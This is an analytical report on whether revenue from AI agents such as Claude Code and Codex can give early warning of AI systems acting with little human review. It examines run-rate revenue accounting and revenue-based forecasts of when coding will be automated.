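# Agent revenue as a leading indicator of AI autonomy risks

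## What is being predicted, and what would make revenue an early sign of it?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, making purchases or sending an email rather than only drafting it. Sales of agents, especially those that write software, have grown very fast since late 2025, and some forecasters now use AI companies' revenue to predict when AI will do whole jobs unaided. The same figures matter to people who worry about accidents and misuse. If they could tell from sales that AI systems would soon be acting with hardly anyone checking, they would have time to prepare.

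It is unclear whether sales can give that warning, because customers pay for useful work whether or not they closely supervise the agent doing it. Rising revenue may mean that customers are handing over decisions they used to make themselves, or only that many people like a tool they keep under close supervision.

The sales figure that AI companies usually publish is run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The simplest version multiplies the latest month's revenue by 12 (Willison, 2026). According to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. A company with $1 billion in usage fees over 28 days and $200 million in monthly subscriptions would therefore report $13 billion + $2.4 billion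 = $15.4 billion. Anthropic's own figure was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. The figure reflects changes in buying within weeks, but it is volatile because usage fees from an unusually busy month are multiplied by 13. Anthropic cautions that it is not a forecast.

Human review means that a person approves an agent's action beforehand, watches the agent work, or checks the result before it takes effect. People swap one kind of review for another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its products, describes how new users tend to approve actions one by one, while experienced users more often let the agent run and interrupt when something goes wrong. Counting only approvals would therefore overstate how much control experienced users give up.

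### Capability, granted autonomy and autonomy risk

Capability is what an AI system can do when tested. Granted autonomy is how much an agent is allowed to do without a person approving or checking its actions. Autonomy risk is the chance of serious harm from AI systems acting with little human review, whether by error, misuse or pursuit of unintended goals. Writers on agents often fail to distinguish the three, and readers can easily mistake a forecast of one for a forecast of another.

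Suppose a company that runs an online shop has a coding agent that can write a change to the shop's software, test it and deploy it (make it live for customers). Company rules require the agent to ask an engineer before it deploys anything.

Suppose the agent's maker swaps in a better model. The agent can now fix bugs it couldn't fix a month ago, so its capability has increased. But under the same rule, the engineer still reads every change, so the agent's granted autonomy hasn't changed and no unread code reaches a customer.

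Or suppose the model stays the same and the company lets the agent deploy without asking, but only to a practice copy of the shop. The copy holds no customer data, and anyone can wipe it in a minute. The agent has more freedom, but the chance of serious harm has barely changed.

Now suppose the model and the rule stay the same, but the agent sends forty requests a day and the engineer has stopped reading them before clicking "approve". Faulty code can reach the payment page without anyone having looked at it. Autonomy risk has risen, but the company's records still show a human approval for every deployment.

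Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy is the developer's decision and need not follow from its capability. They imagine giving the same agent, with the same model, tools and computer, the same request to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They then vary the user's role through five levels, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. When the user is an operator, the user does the planning, and the agent suggests search queries and summarizes reports on demand. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does the research itself, and the user can comment or pause it but may have no way to take over.

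In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) report two real cases from the oil company ExxonMobil. They rate agents on two separate five-step scales, one for what the agent can do and one for what it may do. One agent finds gaps in drilling-sensor data, works out the cause and starts repair jobs. They judged it able to run at level four, where people set goals but do not approve individual steps. They deployed it at level three, where a person monitors the outcomes and approves consequential actions, because a failed repair job can corrupt other data systems. The company could also restrict the agent to giving advice, or later lift that restriction, without changing its view of what the agent can do. The other agent, which helps engineers run oil wells, could do more but may only advise, because nobody can undo the choice of a wrongly sized part once it is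 down the well. These cases show that some working agents are allowed to do less than they can, but two systems at one firm in a hazardous industry cannot show how common this is.

More autonomous actions also aren't always riskier. Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy and risk of close to a million individual agent actions, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine checks of a computer system's health averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These scores are a model's rough comparative judgments, and some of the actions may have been simulations, but the ordering is plausible.

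In August 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project used revenue to help date the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. This is a forecast of capability, but a company could own such a system and still have someone review every deployment. Most evaluations of agents' autonomy also rely on capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of performance, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026). To use revenue as a warning of autonomy risk, one must show how what agents can do affects what people let them do, and how that could lead to harm.

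### What makes a good leading indicator

Economists call a measurement a leading indicator if it reliably changes before the thing they want to predict. A coincident indicator changes at about the same time, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. For example, builders need approval before they start building homes, so approvals fall before construction does. Hours worked on building sites fall along with construction, and the number of newly finished homes falls months later.

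A leading indicator has to move before the thing it predicts, and its lead has to be fairly steady to be useful. Gyomai and Guidetti (2012), in *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators*, describe how the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, picks series for its early-warning index. It aims for leads that average six to nine months and vary little. If a series turned two months ahead of one recession and two years ahead of the next, a finance ministry would not know when to act on it.

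The indicator must also move for a reason connected to the outcome. The OECD requires a series to have an economic justification as well as a record of leading. The justification is obvious for construction approvals, but for agent revenue it has to explain how sales and supervision affect each other.

Even a series that meets both conditions can raise false alarms, and a good indicator raises few. The Conference Board, an American business research group, publishes an index that combines ten leading series for the US economy. In its *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August*, from 2023, an analyst noted that the index had fallen for nearly a year and a half and warned of a possible recession over the next year. Early in 2024, the group's *About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index* withdrew the forecast. The market newsletter Yardeni QuickTakes' *misleading indicators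 still misleading* pointed out that the group's coincident index, which tracks the current economy, had meanwhile reached a record high. Missed events also count against an indicator, and when the event is a serious accident, a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm.

The OECD tests leading indicators such as construction approvals by removing the long-term trend from each series and comparing what is left with the ups and downs of many past business cycles. Agent revenue is harder to test this way because its history is short and nearly all upward. Almost anything else that has grown since 2023 will seem to move with it, so a shared rise is weak evidence that one gives early warning of the other.

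### The chain from sales to risk

The argument for revenue as an early sign rests on a sequence of causes:

better models → more useful agents → more purchases → more trust → less human review → more exposure to harm

Purchases come in the middle of this sequence. If the sequence holds, revenue rises after models improve, because customers buy an agent once it has become useful. It rises before supervision loosens, because customers relax only after they have used the agent for a while. Revenue might therefore be a lagging indicator of capability and a leading indicator of the autonomy customers grant. However, any step in the sequence can fail to lead to the next.

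A better model makes an agent more useful only if it improves at something the agent's work requires. An agent that must complete a hundred steps in a row gains little from a model that answers exam questions better but still makes a mistake once in every twenty steps. Zheng and colleagues mention in passing that they limit each component of their data agent to three or four steps of reasoning because reliability falls over longer chains.

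Agent revenue doesn't always track how useful agents are. A price cut can lower revenue while people use agents more, and a customer can spend heavily for little benefit. Willison relays an Axios report in which an anonymous consultant said a client spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had set no usage limits for its employees. Multiplied by 12, that month's spending would add $6 billion to run-rate revenue. More commonly, revenue grows without any improvement in the models through diffusion, the gradual spread of an existing product to new customers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) predicts that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow. According to the AI Futures Project, revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of its computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

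Purchases lead to trust only if buyers have good experiences with the product. A public failure could prevent that. Fast growth could also keep average trust from rising, because new customers supervise more closely than established ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, doubled its user base between January and mid-February 2026, and in the same weeks its longest stretches of uninterrupted work became somewhat shorter. Anthropic offers the influx of users as one possible reason. Sales growth could therefore hide a steady rise in autonomy among established users from an observer who sees only the averages.

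Trust need not reduce review where a law, an insurer or company policy requires a person to sign off. It may also change only the form of review, as when people stop approving each step and start monitoring. But there is also pressure to reduce review. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that an agent gains autonomy only as outside direction and oversight become rarer or weaker. Anthropic also argues that current models could handle more autonomy than users give them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. If so, review could fall a long way without a new model or any new customers, and revenue might give little warning.

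Finally, less review increases exposure to harm only where the agent's actions matter and are hard to reverse. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that commits changes to a code repository, where an engineer can restore the earlier version, with one that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. For the same reason, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a proposal for rating agents by inspecting their code, treats impact and oversight as separate attributes. Millions of unsupervised agents that sort meeting notes could earn a lot of money without endangering anyone, while a few agents with access to a power grid could be dangerous and add very little to sales.

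Even if all the links hold, events may happen in a different order. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic charges for much of its service by usage and that its agents use more computing power than its other products. A customer who stops approving each step can leave an agent working all night, which makes the next bill higher. Revenue would then rise only after review had fallen, making it a coincident or lagging indicator of granted autonomy. A better model could also increase sales and lead customers to supervise less, without either change causing the other. In that case, revenue would still be useful to a forecaster if it reliably changed first.

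Revenue also feeds back into the start of the sequence. AI companies spend it on computing power to build better models, which bring in more revenue, a cycle that You and Bye call the compute feedback loop. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and its infrastructure, and that under some of the contracts it must pay even if it uses less than it ordered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing for its stock market listing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with the claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If the loop works, revenue helps cause later autonomy as well as predict it. Even a bank that checks every line its coding agent writes helps pay for a future model that somebody else may use without such checks.

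The loop would break if chips or electricity ran short, if larger training runs gave disappointing returns, or if the new computing power went to serving customers instead of training models. Investors can also pay for computing power before customers do. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion of it, so it could keep buying computing power for some time even if sales stalled. Revenue would then affect the next models mainly by shaping investors' expectations.

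## How fast is revenue from AI agents growing, and what do the figures count?

Most published revenue figures cover everything an AI company sells, and agents account for only part of it. The best long series combines Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, You and Bye put the two companies' combined run-rate revenue at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. By August 2026 it was $105 billion. Revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then grew 3.5-fold in under eight months, which would be about 7.5-fold over a full year.

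The combined total is useful because Anthropic overtook OpenAI from far behind, and a customer who switches from OpenAI to Anthropic speeds up Anthropic's growth without adding to the total. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had a run rate of more than $20 billion and Anthropic about $9 billion, according to *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about competition between the two companies' coding agents. Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, and OpenAI was at over $40 billion by August.

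Growth may have been slowing during 2026. You and Bye note that the two companies nearly doubled in one quarter to roughly $55 billion at the end of March, then took about four months to double again. They warn that the dates and amounts are too uncertain for exact calculations.

### Anthropic's filing

Firmer numbers for Anthropic became public when it prepared to sell shares on the stock market. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document that US companies submit before such a sale, with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26 and amended it on November 2 and November 10. Booked revenue is what a company records in its accounts for a period that has ended. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter review of the filing, puts Anthropic's booked revenue at $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Williams's *Anthropic's financials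 are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

The first amendment added third-quarter revenue, which was $16.956 billion, up from $11.555 billion in the second quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). These 2026 accounts are unaudited. Quarter-over-quarter growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The second amendment gave a run rate of $81 billion for October 31, up from about $71 billion a month earlier by Ehsan's calculation.

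OpenAI's figures are less certain because they come from company statements and press reports. According to Huxiu, the Wall Street Journal reported, based on non-public accounts, that OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 18% more than in the first. Huxiu also cites internal data obtained by CNBC showing that the company's revenue run rate rose about 35% between the start of July and late August.

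### Coding agents

Claude Code has the best-documented revenue of any single agent. Anthropic disclosed that the product had passed a run rate of $2.5 billion in February 2026, a figure that also appears in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Later figures are estimates by TickerTrends, a data-tracking firm that extrapolates from Anthropic's number. Huxiu reports that these estimates passed $6 billion by the end of March, $10 billion by the end of April and $14 billion in June. Growth then nearly stopped, with the estimate rising only from $14.26 billion on July 6 to $14.35 billion on July 27, before it reached $15.12 billion on August 10.

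Anthropic as a whole kept growing in those weeks. Its run rate rose by more than $18 billion between the end of May and the end of July, and if TickerTrends is right, Claude Code supplied at most a little over $4 billion of that. Much of the rest probably came from companies that pay to connect their own software to Claude. Several of them, including Cursor, Cognition and GitHub Copilot, sell coding tools themselves, so a flat estimate for Claude Code doesn't show that spending on coding agents had levelled off.

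The public data on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are mostly user counts. According to Huxiu's article, Codex had more than 3 million weekly users in early April 2026, more than 4 million two weeks later and more than 5 million on June 2. In June, about a fifth of Codex users were already analysts, marketers and other non-programmers. OpenAI announced about 10 million users on July 21 and about 20 million in August, but the July count also included users of ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, and the August count appears to as well. The fourfold rise from June to August therefore reflects both new users and a broader definition of a user.

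TickerTrends also estimates revenue for Codex, at $8.83 billion in August with growth of 20.8% over four weeks. The firm estimates OpenAI's revenue from business customers and assumes that 45% of it comes from Codex. If the true share were 30%, Codex's revenue would be about $5.9 billion, and at 60% it would be about $11.8 billion. The growth rate would be 20.8% in every case, because with a fixed share it equals the growth rate of OpenAI's business revenue. The estimate therefore can't show whether Codex is growing faster or slower than OpenAI's other products.

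Customer spending offers a partial check. Weave, a company that tracks software teams, followed more than 200 businesses through the first half of 2026. Huxiu, citing The Information, reports that their active Claude Code users tripled and the cost per user more than doubled, so their total spending on Claude Code rose more than sixfold. TickerTrends puts Claude Code's growth at between five and six times from February to June. The two growth figures are close enough to make the spring surge credible, although Weave's customers may be keener on AI than most companies.

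| Date | Product or company | Run-rate revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Anthropic | about $9 billion | reported |
| End of July 2026 | Anthropic | about $65 billion | reported |
| September 30, 2026 | Anthropic | about $71 billion | Ehsan's calculation |
| October 31, 2026 | Anthropic | about $81 billion | filed, not independently verified |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | $13 billion | reported |
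| August 2026 | OpenAI | over $40 billion | company-stated |
| February 2026 | Claude Code | over $2.5 billion | company-stated |
| June 2026 | Claude Code | over $14 billion | outside estimate |
| August 10, 2026 | Claude Code | about $15.1 billion | outside estimate |
| August 10, 2026 | Codex | about $8.8 billion | outside estimate with an assumed share |

### What the figures leave out or count differently

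Run-rate revenue is higher than booked revenue whenever sales are rising. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists run rates for Anthropic of $1 billion in December 2024 and $9 billion at the end of 2025. The company booked only about half of that $9 billion in 2025, because it had earned far less in the spring than in December. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion, well short of the $81 billion run rate one month later. That run rate is also more than double the $33.2 billion that Anthropic booked in the first nine months of 2026, so it would be a mistake to read it as a year's income.

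The filed run rate also has weaknesses. EconoTimes notes that it rests on Anthropic's internal data, and Ehsan adds that it can swing with holidays and can include fees from customers later found to have broken the company's usage policies. The run rate is separate from the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised from investors in November, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

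Some press reports in September 2026 gave Anthropic a run rate of more than $100 billion, but the later filing, which is the better guide, suggests a lower figure. The company booked just under $17 billion for July, August and September together. Its run rate was reportedly $65 billion by the end of July, so July and August probably brought in at least $5 billion each. That leaves at most about $7 billion for September, or $84 billion a year, and Ehsan's figure for the end of that month is lower still. The press reports may have attributed the combined total for Anthropic and OpenAI to Anthropic alone, or presented a forecast as a current figure.

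Anthropic and OpenAI account differently for sales made through cloud platforms, so their revenue figures are not directly comparable. Many customers buy AI models through a platform such as Amazon's, which keeps part of the payment. If a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $30, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and treats the $30 as a cost (gross reporting), while OpenAI records only the $70 it receives (net reporting). You and Bye point out that this inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. Their $105 billion total therefore mixes gross and net revenue. Each company's growth can still be compared over time, as long as the share of its sales that goes through cloud platforms stays about the same.

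Totals for the whole industry can count the same money twice. If a programmer pays a coding-tool company $20 and that company pays Anthropic $12 for the model behind the tool, the two firms report $32 of revenue from $20 of spending. In an estimate cited by You and Bye, the research newsletter Exponential View corrects for this and puts the run rate of the entire generative AI industry at about $175 billion in June 2026.

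Separating agent revenue from chatbot revenue is getting harder. A subscriber who pays one monthly fee may ask for recipes, have an agent rewrite a database, or do both. OpenAI has moved Codex into ChatGPT, where it shares a usage allowance with ChatGPT Work. Anthropic began merging its chat app with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. Customers can now go from a simple question to a multi-step task in the same conversation. Combining the two makes revenue much less useful for predicting autonomy, because answering a question involves no action that a person could fail to review.

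Relabelling causes a similar problem among ordinary software companies. A firm that has sold a scripted customer-service chatbot for years can start calling it an agent without changing the code. Its existing sales then count as agent revenue, and the market appears to jump. This should have little effect on Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals, since Claude Code and Codex do run code and edit files. But anyone adding up agent revenue across hundreds of vendors has to check whether each product has tools that let it act.

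### Users, work and prices

Revenue can be broken down into three parts:

revenue = number of users × work per user × price per unit of work

Suppose 100 engineers at a company each have an agent fix 10 bugs a month at $10 per fix. The company pays 100 × 10 × $10 = $10,000 a month. The agent's maker then releases a model that does the same job for 40% less, the saving Anthropic claims in its filing for Claude Opus 5.5 over Claude Opus 5. At $6 per fix, 125 engineers now use the agent, and each orders 16 fixes a month, so the company pays 125 × 16 × $6 = $12,000. Revenue has risen by 20%, but the number of fixes has doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, so a forecaster who looked only at revenue would miss most of the increase in the agents' work.

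Work per user is the part most closely connected to human review. If an engineer needs half an hour to read a fix properly, the monthly checking time for each engineer in the example has risen from 5 hours to 8. New users bring their own time and attention, whereas extra work per user takes more of existing users' time. Huxiu cites June 2026 research by Anthropic which found that Claude Code users spent an average of about 20 hours a week with the product. They can't add many more hours, so further growth in work per user would have to come mainly from agents that get more done per hour of a person's attention.

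Prices for a fixed level of quality have fallen much faster than in this example. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

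Applying the 13-fold figure directly to revenue would be wrong, because the average price that customers pay falls much more slowly than the price of a fixed benchmark score. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. If the average price of its work had also fallen 13-fold, its customers would have received about 160 times as much work, which is very unlikely.

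The main reason is that customers keep moving to better models. The cost of last year's performance falls sharply when a small new model can match a large old one, but customers who always buy the newest large model don't get that saving. Most of Anthropic's customers seem to buy this way. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, found that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of the company's current revenue. Agents also use more computing power than chatbots, so a job can cost more even when each step costs less.

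AI companies also don't pass on all of their savings to customers. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in early 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. Part of the increase comes from spreading the cost of training models over more sales, but the ratio would have risen less if prices had fallen as fast as the cost of serving customers.

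Nolan reports that Anthropic estimates cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without these price cuts, and with the same usage, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so the cuts lowered it by roughly 3.4%. Four quarters of cuts at that rate would lower prices by about 13%, while a 13-fold fall is a reduction of 92%. The $600 million probably leaves out savings from models that finish a task in fewer steps, which lower the customer's bill without changing the listed price, and so understates the fall in the cost of a finished task. But these savings are almost certainly too small to explain the difference between 13% and 92%.

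Revenue growth has thus understated growth in the work agents do, but nobody outside the companies can tell by how much. The price of a single task can be a misleading guide to that gap. In Weave's data, the cost per Claude Code user more than doubled in the first half of 2026, even though the cost per task was presumably falling, because people gave the agent more or larger jobs.

### Better models or wider adoption?

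You and Bye think revenue has grown both because models have improved and because more people have adopted them. Growth from better models can continue for as long as the models improve, while growth from adoption slows after a few years, once most of the likely customers have signed up. You and Bye leave open whether each new level of ability starts its own wave of adoption or whether demand for AI as a whole eventually runs out.

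On one reading, 2026 was a one-off jump. Coding agents became good enough around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, programmers rushed to buy them, and growth will fade as fewer programmers are left to sign up. OpenAI's revenue also jumped after it released ChatGPT, from about $28 million in 2022 to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023. Growth then slowed, with revenue tripling in 2024.

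Huxiu's account of Claude Code supports this reading. Programmers already work at a computer, their tasks are clear, and automatic tests show whether the agent has done the job. They were the easiest customers to win, and by July most who wanted the product had it. Few other occupations have tests that let a buyer check the work so quickly.

On the other reading, ChatGPT and coding agents are two in a series of jumps. Sales of a new kind of product often follow an S-curve, starting slowly, rising steeply and then leveling off. If a better model opens up a new kind of work just as the previous curve flattens, total revenue keeps climbing. You and Bye suggest that the next jumps could come from agents that take on large projects, or agents that automate office work well beyond coding.

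Both readings are consistent with a slowdown after a surge, so the drop in Anthropic's quarterly growth from 144% to 47% barely helps distinguish them. The timing of the slowdown is more informative. The run rate rose nearly 40% in two months, from about $47 billion in late May to $65 billion at the end of July. It rose only about 9% over the next two months, to $71 billion, and then 14% in October alone. The 47% for the third quarter came largely from growth in May, June and July, and sales were nearly flat for part of the period it covers. These percentages combine press reports, Ehsan's calculation and the filing, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

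Williams calls the reason for the third-quarter slowdown the biggest open question about Anthropic's finances. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practice. Users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. OpenAI's strong growth in July and August fits this explanation, and so do TickerTrends' estimates, which put Claude Code at about 2.4 times the size of Codex in early July and 1.7 times five weeks later. These estimates imply that the two together grew by nearly a fifth while Claude Code barely grew. This suggests that customers were still buying more coding help over the summer, but were getting a larger share of it from OpenAI. The Codex estimate, however, depends on the assumed 45% share.

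October's recovery followed the release of Claude Opus 5.5, as one would expect if better models start new growth. But it also followed the summer holidays, and Mowshowitz mentions claims that usage is seasonally weak in the third quarter, so one month of data isn't enough to separate the two causes. Anthropic expects its growth to slow, possibly significantly, as its revenue gets larger and the market matures.

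Azhar treats the 80% of revenue from recent models as a sign that new models drive growth. That may be true, but the percentage is weaker evidence than it appears. If Anthropic replaced every model with a slightly better one at the same price, and all its customers switched and bought as much as before, all revenue would come from new models but growth would be zero. The figure does show that few customers are content to stay with an old model, so an AI company that stopped releasing better ones could lose sales quickly to rivals, even if overall demand for AI kept growing.

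Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, after accounting for those who left. Total revenue rose about twelvefold. If the two measures cover similar periods, customers from a year ago account for roughly three quarters of current revenue, and new customers for the rest. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900, and about 250 now spend at least $10 million each.

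Most growth therefore came from organizations that were already buying, not from new customers. But adoption also spreads inside a company. A bank that buys Claude Code for 50 programmers and a year later for 450 has multiplied its spending by nine without any programmer using the agent differently. Among Weave's businesses, the number of users tripled and spending per user more than doubled, so both contributed to growth. Some of the new users may have joined only because the models had improved, so the effects of wider adoption and better models can't be fully separated.

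Spending by office workers who don't write code will be the clearest test of whether agent revenue grows in a series of jumps. Business users of Claude who don't code spend less than $75 a month on average, according to Rijo's account of the filing. Anthropic says that Claude Cowork, released as a preview in January 2026, has spread faster than Claude Code had at the same point after its release. Yet Huxiu found no sign in public data, as of August, of a second rise in revenue as steep as Claude Code's in the spring. If these workers' spending climbs after a future model becomes good enough for their work, as programmers' spending did after Opus 4.5, that would be strong evidence for a series of jumps. If it stays near $75 while models keep improving, 2026 will look more like a single jump confined mostly to programmers.

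## How is revenue used to forecast the automation of coding?

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, guesses how much revenue the leading AI company will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder, then extrapolates revenue growth to estimate when the company will reach that amount. The estimate depends on whether the surge of 2026 repeats. The group assumes that growth will slow somewhat but stay very fast.

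The group's first attempt to use revenue was cruder. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) took the leading AI companies' combined revenue, about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, and extrapolated that it would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the whole world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters gave this method some weight but didn't build their model on it, because revenue trends often change and nobody knew what level of revenue would correspond to human-level AI.

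They relied instead on time horizon, the length of coding task that an AI can complete. As late as April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) called it the best single piece of evidence on coding automation. But it is unclear how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite length would be enough. Forecasts also depend heavily on whether the trend will speed up. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, changing that assumption alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) therefore added two methods, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without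 it.

### What the Automated Coder is

An AI counts as an Automated Coder if a company would rather lose its engineers than the AI. This test is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose engineers with AI produce 20 times as much software as they would alone. Without the AI, the company would keep 5% of its output. Leaving wages aside, it would rather lose the engineers once the AI could produce more than that 5% by itself. The company might still get far more done with both and not want to fire anyone.

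The group's 2025 post described the milestone more strictly, as an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. A forecast that uses the August definition could come true while engineers remained very valuable.

### From capability to revenue to a date

The revenue method begins with a measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. No single benchmark works for the whole period, because early models score near zero on hard tests and recent models score near 100% on easy ones. The index uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, the technique places the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on the same scale. The basic formula is:

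score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

Here *s* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores, using models tested on both old and new benchmarks to put the benchmarks on the same scale. The resulting numbers are meaningful only relative to each other, but Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

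Next, the forecasters fitted a curve from ECI to the run-rate revenue of the leading AI developer, leaving out chipmakers such as Nvidia. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Their August model put capability at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. Anthropic's run rate was then about $65 billion, so the historical curve would be:

revenue = $65 billion × 10^((ECI − 161) / 15)

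The third step is to guess the revenue at which the Automated Coder would arrive. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that it is $650 billion. That is ten times $65 billion, so under the formula the ECI must rise 15 points, to 176. At 15 points a year, it would reach that level in one year, around August 2027.

Lifland and his co-authors expect slower growth than this. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they think it will soon slow down, and their median estimates of current growth are between fivefold and sevenfold. At a constant yearly growth rate, the waiting time is:

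years = log(threshold / current revenue) / log(yearly growth)

If revenue grows more slowly, at sixfold a year, it reaches $650 billion in log(10) / log(6) = 1.29 years, or about 15 months, which moves the date to November 2027. If ECI still rises 15 points a year, it reaches about 180 by then, so the same revenue threshold corresponds to a more capable model.

Forecasting through ECI gives the same date as extending the revenue trend over time when capability rises at a steady pace, but the dates differ when the pace changes. If a shortage of data centers halved ECI growth to 7.5 points a year, the first example would take two years instead of one. If AI began to speed up AI research, it would take less than one. A forecaster who only extended the revenue trend would have to guess at these effects separately.

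The full model runs many simulations with different values for its uncertain inputs, and each of the three methods supplies a share of the simulations. All the authors give coding uplift the most weight. Its share in Kokotajlo's forecast is 49.9%, according to text from the model's website that a reader quoted in the AI Futures Project's comment section, so revenue and time horizon together make up the other half. Each forecaster then adjusts the result by judgment. Lifland moves his forecast later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, while Halstead lowers the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

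| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slowed it down, the milestone would come later, but that would not prove the forecasts wrong.

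### How much depends on the guesses

Nobody has yet established what level of revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder, so forecasters have to use judgment to set the threshold. In a discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* on the forum LessWrong, one of the group's forecasters suggested watching for the point at which AI coding revenue is on track to soon exceed the combined income of all software engineers. That income would be $1.5 trillion if there were 30 million engineers earning an average of $50,000.

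An older scenario, *AI 2027*, implies a much lower figure of roughly $100 billion a year in revenue for OpenAI by mid-2027, when AI would be accelerating its own development. In *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027*, FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write parts of the scenario, worked out how OpenAI could reach that figure. About two thirds of the revenue would come from agents, whose sales would have to grow 125-fold in two years, from $0.5 billion to $62.6 billion. Anthropic's run rate alone was $81 billion by October 2026, so sales have come close to the scenario's $100 billion ahead of schedule.

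The threshold could be low, because the Automated Coder could arrive before the revenue it will eventually earn. A company can use a new model internally before selling it. But the threshold could also be high. Customers pay for agents that need a lot of help and for products unrelated to coding, so revenue could grow very large without an Automated Coder.

The table shows how long it would take to reach various thresholds from $65 billion.

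| Threshold | At tenfold yearly growth | At sixfold | At threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| $650 billion | 12 months | 15 months | 25 months |
| $1.5 trillion | 16 months | 21 months | 34 months |
| $6.5 trillion | 24 months | 31 months | 50 months |

If the true threshold is $6.5 trillion instead of $650 billion, the date moves by 12 months at tenfold annual growth but by 25 months at threefold growth. An error in the threshold therefore matters less when growth is very fast. The method becomes much less precise if growth slows, which the authors expect.

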